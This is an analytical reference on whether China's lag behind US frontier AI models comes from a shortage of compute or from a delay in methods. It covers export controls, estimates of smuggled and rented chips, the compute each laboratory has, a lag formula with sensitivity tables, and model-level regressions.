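The October 2022 controls set limits on a chip's arithmetic speed and on how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but almost the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and H100. In October 2023 the US government tightened the limits to cover these new chips, and Nvidia designed the H20, which had much lower arithmetic speed but high memory bandwidth. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for the H20. It lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

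In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. The January 2026 rule let officials decide each application separately. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the rule's conditions, which include independent testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity sold to American customers. Chips that passed through the United States on their way to China also faced a 25% tariff.

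By July 2026 more Chinese companies had licences for Nvidia's H200 chips, but deliveries were still negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). In November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, and that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each (Republic World, *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*).

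On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping China licensed chips from its Hopper family, which includes the H200. She did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The US licensing route was still open, but Beijing was blocking most imports.

The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Even the much weaker H20 sold for about $12,000, and at that price or higher, the quarter's revenue covers at most 200,000 chips. Either Nvidia has not recorded most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales to China, or the estimate is too high. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so if 600,000 of them entered China, they would add more H100e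 than all the legal purchases in the table.

### Smuggled and rented chips

ChinaTalk estimated how much compute Chinese companies could use from each source:

| Source | Median H100e | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
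| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A colleague estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve its models, and also got about 2.8 million. According to ChinaTalk, the two compared results only after finishing. The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates are so uncertain that it could easily be a coincidence.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher figure for smuggling, 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch made a separate estimate for each stage and combined the two.

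For the first stage, Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost nine tenths of that compute, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other a Singaporean cloud company, Megaspeed. Epoch lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, arriving at 530,000 H100e. For the second stage, it multiplied the likely number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each might sell, allowed for sales outside this market, and got 700,000.

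The least certain assumption in the first calculation is that about a quarter of the diverted compute has been detected. Research on tax evasion and corporate fraud influenced that figure, but chip smuggling may be easier or harder to hide than those crimes. The same cases would imply eight times as much smuggling at a 10% detection rate as at 80%.

Other estimates of smuggling are similar but not independent. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, compared with Epoch's 169,000. Epoch's vendor calculation draws on the CNAS model, and ChinaTalk's estimate builds on CNAS's 2024 figures.

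Trade statistics provide separate evidence of smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of servers to China. At the prices and chip mix of the Supermicro case, the difference would pay for about 180,000 H100e. Trade records can disagree for other reasons, so the gap suggests large-scale smuggling but doesn't measure it. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 diverted shipments worth only about $13.4 million, but it counted only chips that the available documents explicitly named.

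Rented compute is even harder to count. ChinaTalk's estimate starts with known projects, such as a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and adds an allowance for undiscovered ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The upper figure is the most that American cloud providers could have available, and there is no evidence that Chinese companies rent anywhere near that much.

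The distance between China and the foreign data centres hardly matters for large training runs, because nearly all the traffic in training is between chips inside the data centre. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for such runs because data takes time to travel that distance, but this objection is weak. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle, as a reader pointed out. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access could now limit this source of compute.

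### Huawei's output

Huawei shipped 507,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2024, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected it to ship 805,000 in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia is expected to make 5.9 million chips that year, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but with less than 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's chips. At the upper end of Epoch's margin of error, that figure would be 6%.

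The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, and 510,000 will use foreign HBM stockpiled by Huawei or smuggled in. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's computing output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

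DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models for users, according to people cited by TechNode (2026). That is about half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, but it equals only 80,000 H100e.

Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it. If the chips are Huawei's and need as much power per H100e as those at Horinger, the full site would hold roughly 270,000 to 480,000 H100e, or a third to a half of Huawei's output for 2026. Z.ai will therefore probably take a long time to fill it.

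China's share of the chips that companies own probably fell again in 2026. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of Google's own AI chips in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than twice Huawei's output for the whole year.

### What one laboratory can use

Epoch AI has estimated how much compute five American laboratories used at the end of 2025, including research, training and serving customers:

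| Laboratory | Median H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converted into H100e by estimating the mix of Nvidia chips. Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains that OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16 billion leads to a broadly similar result. The estimate leaves out chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which might add another 25%.

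There is no equally good estimate for any Chinese laboratory. Epoch's tracker does not cover them, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba do not appear to have disclosed their total capacity. National totals set a rough ceiling. On ChinaTalk's figures, all the AI chips inside China amount to about 1.8 million H100e, almost the same as OpenAI's capacity. A Chinese laboratory that controlled a fifth of all the compute China owns, smuggles and rents would have about 560,000 H100e, less than SpaceXAI has.

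Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax combined, which gives a tighter limit for those two companies. If all three paid similar prices, the two Chinese companies together had less than about 120,000 H100e. This bound is rough because prices may have differed and Anthropic's capacity at the end of the year was higher than its average.

The firmest figure for DeepSeek is a minimum of 2,048 H800s, the training cluster described in its December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3. The company has clearly expanded since then. Moonshot's total is hard to infer from its models, since it could have trained them with several thousand H100e or with a small part of a far larger fleet. Alibaba probably has much more than either, because it runs a large cloud business and designs its own chips, but outsiders cannot tell how much of that capacity its Qwen team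 uses.

OpenAI therefore likely has ten times as much compute as a smaller Chinese laboratory such as Z.ai. The gap with Alibaba may be narrower. Both gaps may have changed since the end of 2025, because OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 budget, and Z.ai has begun to use its new data centre.

### The compute of one training run

Analysts usually estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. The factor is six because each token requires about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. Many recent models send each token through only a small part of the network, so analysts count only the parameters in that part, called active parameters.

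DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters would give a result 18 times too high.

DeepSeek's technical report also gives the training time, 2.79 million H800 hours, which allows a check on the compute figure. Dividing the compute by that time gives 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip, about a sixth of the chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. That is plausible for a large run, in which chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

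At the same rate per H100e, the Horinger data centre could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in about 34 hours, although Huawei's chips would probably be slower in practice. Epoch's model database has estimates for several larger runs:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch's label |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Not speculative |
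| Qwen3-Max | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Not speculative |

Horinger would need about a month to supply the compute for GPT-5's final training run, and seven months for Grok 4's. OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025 could supply the compute for GPT-5's run in about 32 hours. A model's final training run can therefore be a small part of a laboratory's work, and its size is a poor guide to how many chips the laboratory has.

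On these estimates, GPT-5 took 4.4 times as much training compute as Qwen3-Max, and Grok 4 took 33 times as much. The ratios are very uncertain, because analysts have to guess at least one of the numbers in the formula for most closed models. If the estimates for GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max were each off by up to a factor of two, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.1 to 18. American runs also differ greatly in size, and Grok 4's estimate is more than seven times GPT-5's.

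Epoch appears to have published no comparable estimates for Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both have open weights, so outsiders can count the active parameters, but the number of training tokens is harder to determine. For a model with 50 billion active parameters, every 10 trillion tokens would add 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The formula leaves out much of the work behind a finished model. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about six. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, generating and training on a trillion tokens would take another 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 9% of the compute used in DeepSeek-V3's original training. Developers seldom publish how many tokens they use at this stage.

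Synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, also takes compute to produce. A model with 200 billion active parameters would need 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to write 5 trillion tokens, which is more than half of DeepSeek-V3's training compute. If a developer gets such text from a rival's service, the computation runs in the rival's data centres, and neither company's training estimate includes it.

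The formula also omits failed runs and experiments, although Epoch AI estimated that experiments and other research took most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. DeepSeek states in its technical report that the hours it reported for V3 likewise cover only the official training run and exclude earlier research and tests.

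## What each explanation predicts

A seven-month lag could come from a shortage of compute, a delay in methods reaching China, or both. A short formula shows how large the shortage and the delay would each have to be, and how the lag should change if either one does. The formula and its results are this reference's own arithmetic, not a published finding.

### A formula for the lag

The formula builds on a relationship in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI's method. Capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, so each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Better methods raise the whole line, and doubling their efficiency adds as many points as doubling compute. Capability therefore depends on compute multiplied by efficiency, which researchers call effective compute.

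Suppose the leader's training compute grows g-fold a year and its methods become a-fold more efficient. Its effective compute then grows by a factor of g × a each year. The follower has 1/k of the leader's compute, growing at the same rate, and uses the methods that the leader had d years ago. Its effective compute is therefore smaller by a factor of k for the missing compute and aᵈ for the late methods. The lag, L, is the time the leader needed to grow by both factors together:

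(g × a)ᴸ = k × aᵈ

Taking natural logarithms (ln) and solving for L gives:

L = (ln k + d ln a) / (ln g + ln a)

In the numerator, ln k is the shortfall from having less compute, and d ln a is the shortfall from learning methods late. Dividing by the denominator, the leader's yearly rate of progress, converts these shortfalls into time. L and d are in years.

With g = 5 and a = 3, the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The value of g is an assumed round number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites compute growth of 4.1-fold a year for notable models and faster growth for the top performers.

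With these values, a seven-month lag fits several very different situations:

- The follower has the leader's methods immediately but about a fifth of its compute (k = 4.9).
- It has a third of the compute (k = 3) and learns methods about five months late.
- It has as much compute as the leader but learns methods about 17 months late.

An analyst therefore cannot tell from the length of the lag alone whether it comes from compute or secrets. That requires measuring k or d directly, or observing how the lag changes when one of them does.

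Doubling the ratio k adds 3.1 months to the lag, whether k goes from 2 to 4 or from 10 to 20. A one-month delay in methods adds only about 12 days, because the follower's compute keeps growing while it uses the old methods. If late methods were the only cause, they would therefore have to be 17 months late to produce a seven-month lag.

### How fast methods improve

The value of a is the least certain number in the formula. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated it from how well about 231 models, published between 2012 and 2023, predicted the next word in standard collections of text. The paper took an existing equation that relates prediction error to a model's number of parameters and the amount of text in its training. It added terms that let each parameter and each word count for more every year, then fitted the equation to the data. The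 compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain a year. The 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a gain of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. The estimate covers only pretraining, so it leaves out the training that turned language models into reasoning models.

In their 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues instead used ability scores from many benchmarks. To estimate how much compute alone raises ability, they compared models within three of Meta's Llama families, where models share a training recipe but differ in size. They then credited better methods with the rise in frontier ability that extra compute could not explain. Their central estimate is that methods improve sixfold a year. However, the estimated effect of compute is based on only twelve Llama models, and results from the three families range from no improvement to 50-fold.

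The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. The paper takes a fixed score on the Artificial Analysis index, finds each model that reached it with less training compute than any before it, and fits a line through those models to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. It repeats this for other scores, using models from 2023 to 2025. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

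Two of Alibaba's models show such a fall. According to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the requirement would fall 40-fold in a year. But the method is fragile, with rates for individual scores running from twofold to 30,000-fold. The highest rate comes from a trend line that starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with a great deal of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a similar score about a week later with much less, a difference too large to come from a week's improvement in methods. Dropping Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B lowers the weighted average to 44-fold and leaves the median at 16-fold. The researcher's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

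After reviewing these estimates, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

### How much the answer depends on the estimate

The table applies the formula with g = 5 to each estimate. The middle columns assume that the follower learns methods without delay. The last column shows the delay in methods that would reconcile a seven-month lag with a tenfold compute ratio.

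| Yearly gain in efficiency (a) | Source | Lag if k = 10 (months) | Compute ratio that would explain a seven-month lag | Implied delay in methods (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 10.2 | 4.9 | −7.9 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 8.1 | 7.3 | −2.1 |
| 10 | Epoch AI | 7.1 | 9.8 | −0.1 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 6.3 | 12.9 | 1.1 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 4.8 | 27.9 | 3.0 |

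With a tenfold compute ratio, the predicted lag falls from about ten months to about five as the rate of progress in methods, a, rises from 3 to 60. Faster progress in methods shortens the lag because the follower gets those methods too. It also makes compute matter less, so doubling the compute ratio, k, adds 3.1 months to the lag when a is 3 but 1.5 months when a is 60.

The last column matters most for the argument about secrets. A negative delay means the follower does better than its compute and the leader's current methods would allow. Its own methods could be better than the leader's, it could be borrowing capability from the leader's models, or the true compute ratio could be smaller than ten. With a seven-month lag and a tenfold compute ratio, secrets cannot explain any of the lag if methods improve threefold a year, but they could account for a three-month delay if methods improve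 60-fold a year.

The estimates of 3 and 6 for a measure progress at the frontier, meaning how much more the leading laboratories get from their compute each year. MIRI's figures instead measure catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. Catch-up can be faster because of distillation.

The catch-up rate is the better choice for a follower that is free to learn from existing models. The compute needed to match an old American model falls at that rate while the follower's own compute grows, and the follower catches up when its compute reaches the amount needed. The frontier rate is better for a follower that has to rely on methods alone. An analyst who uses the catch-up rate and also subtracts something for distillation counts distillation twice, because the rate already includes it. The catch-up rate may also be too high for this purpose,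 because it comes from scores on popular benchmarks and newer models have had more training aimed at such tests.

Another problem with the 2024 estimate is that its equation assumes all laboratories have equally good methods on any given date, which amounts to setting d to zero for everyone. This makes the estimate poorly suited to testing whether secrets matter. Epoch AI reports researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that the assumption could also badly distort the result, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

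The lag also depends on g. At a = 3, lowering g from 5 to 4.1 raises the lag for a tenfold compute ratio from 10.2 to 11.0 months, and lowering it to 2 raises the lag to 15.4 months. There is some support for a value as low as 2, since Epoch AI observes that capability rose over the previous year without much growth in training compute. But g and a together have to match the pace at which frontier scores have risen, so a low value for one requires a high value for the other.

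The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues estimates how much ability increases with compute, and using its central estimate avoids having to choose either rate. When that estimate is converted to the ECI's scale, using two models that appear on both scales, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 9 points. The frontier gains 14 points a year, so that gain takes 7.9 months. Using each Llama family separately gives 5.6 to 9.4 months. This range is narrower than the one in the table, but it still depends on twelve models, none of them a reasoning model.

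### What should happen over time

If compute is the main constraint, the lag should rise and fall with the compute ratio. With g = 5 and a = 3, a rise in the ratio from 5 to 10 would lengthen the lag from 7.1 to 10.2 months. If the leader's compute grew fivefold a year and the follower's only threefold, the lag would grow by 2.3 months a year. The measured lag should change only after a delay, because a laboratory has to install its chips and then train and release a model.

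The lag can also change when the compute ratio doesn't. At the frontier's earlier pace of 6 points a year, the 9-point gap that a tenfold ratio produces would mean a lag of 18 months instead of eight. So when the whole field speeds up, the lag shortens even if the follower gets no extra chips and learns no secrets. It would shrink gradually, over the eight months that the leader needs to gain 9 points at the new pace. A test of the compute explanation has to allow for the acceleration of 2024, which Epoch AI estimates at 90% from April.

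If secrets are the main constraint, individual discoveries should change the lag. If the leader found a method that tripled its efficiency overnight, the gain would equal 4.9 months of ordinary progress with g = 5 and a = 3, or 5.7 ECI points at the recent pace. This is close to the 6.0-point difference between Epoch AI's scores for o1-mini and o1.

The score gap widens on the day of the discovery. The backward-looking lag takes longer to change, because the follower is still passing levels that the leader reached before the discovery. The table shows a follower that starts seven months behind and learns the method either three or 15 months after the leader. Its efficiency then triples, as the leader's did.

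| Months since the discovery | Lag if the follower learns the method after 3 months | Lag if it learns the method after 15 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 7 | 10 |
| 12 | 7 | 11.9 |
| 15 | 7 | 7 |

A method that spreads quickly shortens the lag temporarily. If the follower adopts the method three months after its discovery, the follower then reaches levels that the leader skipped on the day of the discovery, so the lag is three months. The lag then returns to seven months because the follower still has less compute. A method that stays secret doesn't affect the lag for seven months, then lengthens it to almost twelve months until the follower learns the method. An analyst who looks only at the months just after a discovery could therefore wrongly conclude that the leader has no secret method.

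Discoveries of this size may account for much of the progress in methods. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a single change of architecture, from older networks called LSTMs to Transformers, produced 72% of the efficiency gains they could measure up to 2023, on a logarithmic scale. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, so it didn't remain a secret. A private discovery of similar importance would clearly change the lag, whereas a steady supply of small secrets would be hard to distinguish from a constant disadvantage in compute.

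If diffusion is rapid, d stays near zero and compute determines the rest of the lag. Even the roughly three months a new training run takes would add only 1.2 months.

| Explanation | If the compute ratio doubles | After a major discovery by the leader | If both sides had equal compute | Follower's results for the compute it used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-bound lead | Lag grows by 1.5 to 3 months | No lasting change | Lag nearly disappears | As good as the leader's |
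| Secrets-bound lead | Little direct change | Lag grows after some months, then falls when the method becomes known | Most of the lag remains | Worse than the leader's |
| Rapid diffusion | Lag grows by 1.5 to 3 months, or less if the follower can borrow capability | Lag dips, then returns to its old level | Lag nearly disappears | As good as the leader's, or better with borrowed capability |

The rows for compute and rapid diffusion are similar, so evidence that methods spread within weeks would count against secrets as the source of the lead but not against compute.

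### Where the formula can mislead

The formula assumes that a new method helps small and large training runs equally. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training LSTMs and Transformers at different sizes. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Most other changes the researchers tested gave small gains that did not depend on scale. They conclude that developers with the most compute have benefited most from better methods.

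If that holds for today's models, some of the apparent progress in methods is really growth in compute, and the formula understates the effect of a chip shortage. With k = 10, a = 3 and no delay in methods, the lag would be 13.7 months instead of 10.2 if half of the yearly gain in efficiency came from running the same methods at a larger scale. If all of it did, the follower would have to wait until its compute equalled what the leader had used, which takes 17 months at fivefold yearly growth. However, the experiments used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the results to runs many thousands of times larger. They also did not run experiments on data quality, which may explain much of the progress.

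A shortage of compute can also look like a shortage of secrets, because laboratories use experiments to find good methods. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A laboratory that lacks the chips for large experiments may therefore adopt the wrong methods or find the right ones late. This raises d in the formula, and an analyst would classify the resulting lag as secrets-bound even though more chips would remove it. With a = 3, a six-month delay in methods caused by a lack of experiments would put 2.4 months of the lag in the wrong category.

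Using a single value of d is another simplification, because some improvements spread faster than others. Any laboratory can use a published architecture at once, but its rivals can keep their training data private. Epoch AI thinks that better data may account for most of the progress usually credited to algorithms, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. Suppose a sixfold yearly gain consists of a twofold gain from published methods, which the follower gets immediately, and a threefold gain from data, which it matches six months late. The delay in data would add 1.9 months to the lag, and a survey of how quickly Chinese laboratories adopt published methods would not capture it.

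Borrowing capability through distillation works in the other direction, because it lets a follower skip some of the leader's spending. If this makes its compute go m times as far, the lag becomes:

L = (ln k − ln m + d ln a) / (ln g + ln a)

With a tenfold compute ratio, a = 3 and no delay in methods, m = 3 would cut the lag from 10.2 months to 5.3. The saving can be larger. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capability with 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. That would mean m = 33, but BERT was tiny by today's standards, and the same saving may not be possible for a frontier model.

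Distillation alone also cannot put the follower ahead, since it needs a stronger model to learn from. A follower that relies on distillation should be able to stay close behind the leader with far less compute, but should slow down if the leader stops releasing its best models or blocks access to them.

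## Checking whether the lag follows compute

If compute sets the lag, the lag should grow when Chinese developers fall further behind in chips, and laboratories with more compute should have better models. The record since 2023 fits neither prediction closely. Some of the mismatches arise because analysts have to guess the training compute of most closed models, but others are too large for bad estimates to explain.

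### China's share of chips and the lag over time

Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute had fallen to just over 5% by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The lag did not grow as that share fell. On the strict ECI count, it averaged about eleven months in 2024, five in 2025 and six in 2026. At first sight, this is evidence against the compute explanation.

The score gap is a fairer test than the lag in months, which shrinks when the frontier advances faster, even if the shortage of chips stays the same. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.2 ECI points at the end of 2023 and 9.6 at the end of 2024. In Epoch AI's data for the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led Qwen3-Max by 8.7. All three gaps are close to the 9 points that a tenfold shortage of compute should produce, so Chinese developers may have had about the same fraction of American compute throughout.

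The gap was much smaller in July 2025, at 2.7 points, and in July 2026, at 5.2. If compute alone determined the gap, the American advantage in compute would have been only twofold at the first date and fourfold at the second. Chinese laboratories can't have gained and lost that many chips within months, so compute does not explain these swings, and release dates probably explain most of them.

A falling share of compute should also have only a small effect on the gap. If Chinese laboratories' compute halved relative to American laboratories', the gap should widen by 2.7 points, or a little over two months. Epoch's 90% interval for Qwen3-Max alone spans 13 points, so a change of that size could easily go undetected in the record.

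There are three more reasons why the share of owned chips is a poor guide to what Chinese laboratories could train:

- Chinese companies bought about 238,000 A800 and H800 chips before the October 2023 controls. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, less than 1% of that number, so the controls had not yet made a run of that size difficult.
- The 5% leaves out smuggled and rented chips, which make up about half of the compute available to Chinese companies on ChinaTalk's estimates. If those sources grew quickly, China's real share may have fallen less, or even risen.
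- New chips take time to affect models. Epoch AI allows one or two quarters between a chip's sale and its first use, and training and testing a model take several months more. Chips sold in late 2025 would have affected few models before mid-2026.

The delay matters because American capacity grew quickly in 2025. By the same estimates, OpenAI had about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Its compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. If compute explains the lead, the gap should therefore be wider from the second half of 2026. GPT-6 Astra's lead of almost 10 points over Kimi K3 fits that prediction, but the American lead had been just as large in April.

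### Models that break the pattern

Comparing individual models gives a more direct test. These figures come from Epoch AI's US–China data, which label how reliable each compute estimate is:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch's confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | Feb 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Likely | 138.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 141.6 |
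| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | Jul 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |

Grok 3 used about 88 times as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 but scored slightly lower. At 9 points for each tenfold increase in compute, it should have scored about 17 points higher than DeepSeek-R1.

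Reasoning training explains part of this. R1 is a reasoning model, whereas Epoch appears to have tested Grok 3 without a reasoning mode. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. That still leaves Grok 3 with a ninefold compute advantage. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, scored 136.5, only 2.2 points below Grok 3, with about a hundredth of the compute.

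Grok 4 and GPT-5 are both reasoning models and came out a month apart. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 used 7.6 times as much compute as GPT-5, yet it scored 2.6 points lower. If the estimate were 2.8 times too high for Grok 4 and 2.8 times too low for GPT-5, the two models would have used about the same amount of compute, and GPT-5 would still have scored higher.

Alibaba's Qwen3 model and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took almost the same compute and came out eleven days apart, but the Qwen3 model scored 5.6 points higher on the index. This counts against the view that American laboratories lead because of better methods, although OpenAI had little reason to put its best methods into a model it was giving away. Alibaba may also have focused its training more on the kinds of task in the index.

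Each of these figures covers a single training run. A laboratory's total compute fits the ranking better. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had the most compute at the end of 2025, and they have made most of the models that have led the ECI. But success also helps a laboratory get more compute. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and that it then signed several large contracts for more chips. Anthropic had reached the frontier before that, although its cloud bills were reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025.

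Meta is the clearest case of a company with plenty of chips and weaker models. At the end of 2025 it owned the equivalent of about 2.3 million H100 chips, roughly twice as many as all Chinese companies combined, yet in May 2026 Epoch AI described it as trying to catch up. Perhaps half of those chips ran the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Meta's apps, and the company made frontier models a priority only in late 2025. Still, Llama 4 Behemoth did not clearly beat rivals' best models, even though it was trained with more than three times as much compute as GPT-4.

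Mistral, a French company that faces no American chip controls, also trailed. Its Mistral Medium 3 scored 134.9 in May 2025, below the DeepSeek-V3 update from six weeks earlier. Epoch has no compute estimate for Mistral Medium 3, so the score shows only that being free to buy chips does not guarantee a model near the frontier.

### The "secret sauce" regression

Mertens and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looked for the same relationship across 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They left out reasoning models and fitted this equation:

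ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's MMLU-Pro score, corrected for guessing, and c is its training compute. δ is the progress shared by all developers in a given period, ν is each developer's own advantage, and ε is what remains for the individual model. The estimate of β was 0.79, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2, which raises a score of 50% to 69%.

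A developer with advantage ν gets as much from its compute as a small, little-known developer would get from 10^(ν/β) times the compute. That multiplier is 2.3 for DeepSeek and 60.5 for Microsoft. The paper's coefficients also imply multipliers of about 7 for Alibaba's Qwen, 9 for Anthropic and 10 for OpenAI. The margins of error for OpenAI and Anthropic are too wide for the regression to show that either had better methods than Qwen.

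Models from the same company also differed widely in efficiency. After adjusting for developer, date and compute, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores across the full sample, and factors specific to each model explained 47%.

The much larger share attributed to compute at the frontier, 80–90%, comes from breaking down the difference between two models' scores. Meta's Llama 2 70B was the best model in the study's first period, at 30.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was the best in the last, at 84.6%. That is a rise of 2.5 in log-odds, the left-hand side of the equation. More compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta 0.3, while GPT-4.5's poor efficiency for an OpenAI model subtracted 1.3.

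Nobody seems to have published a detailed critique of the regression, but two of its compute figures look wrong. For GPT-4.5, the researchers used an outside estimate of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Even at the top of both ranges, with every chip running at its full 16-bit speed, that comes to 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the chips ran at a third of full speed, which is more realistic, the study's figure is more than eight times too high. Correcting it lowers compute's contribution from 2.9 to about 2.2, which is still most of the rise.

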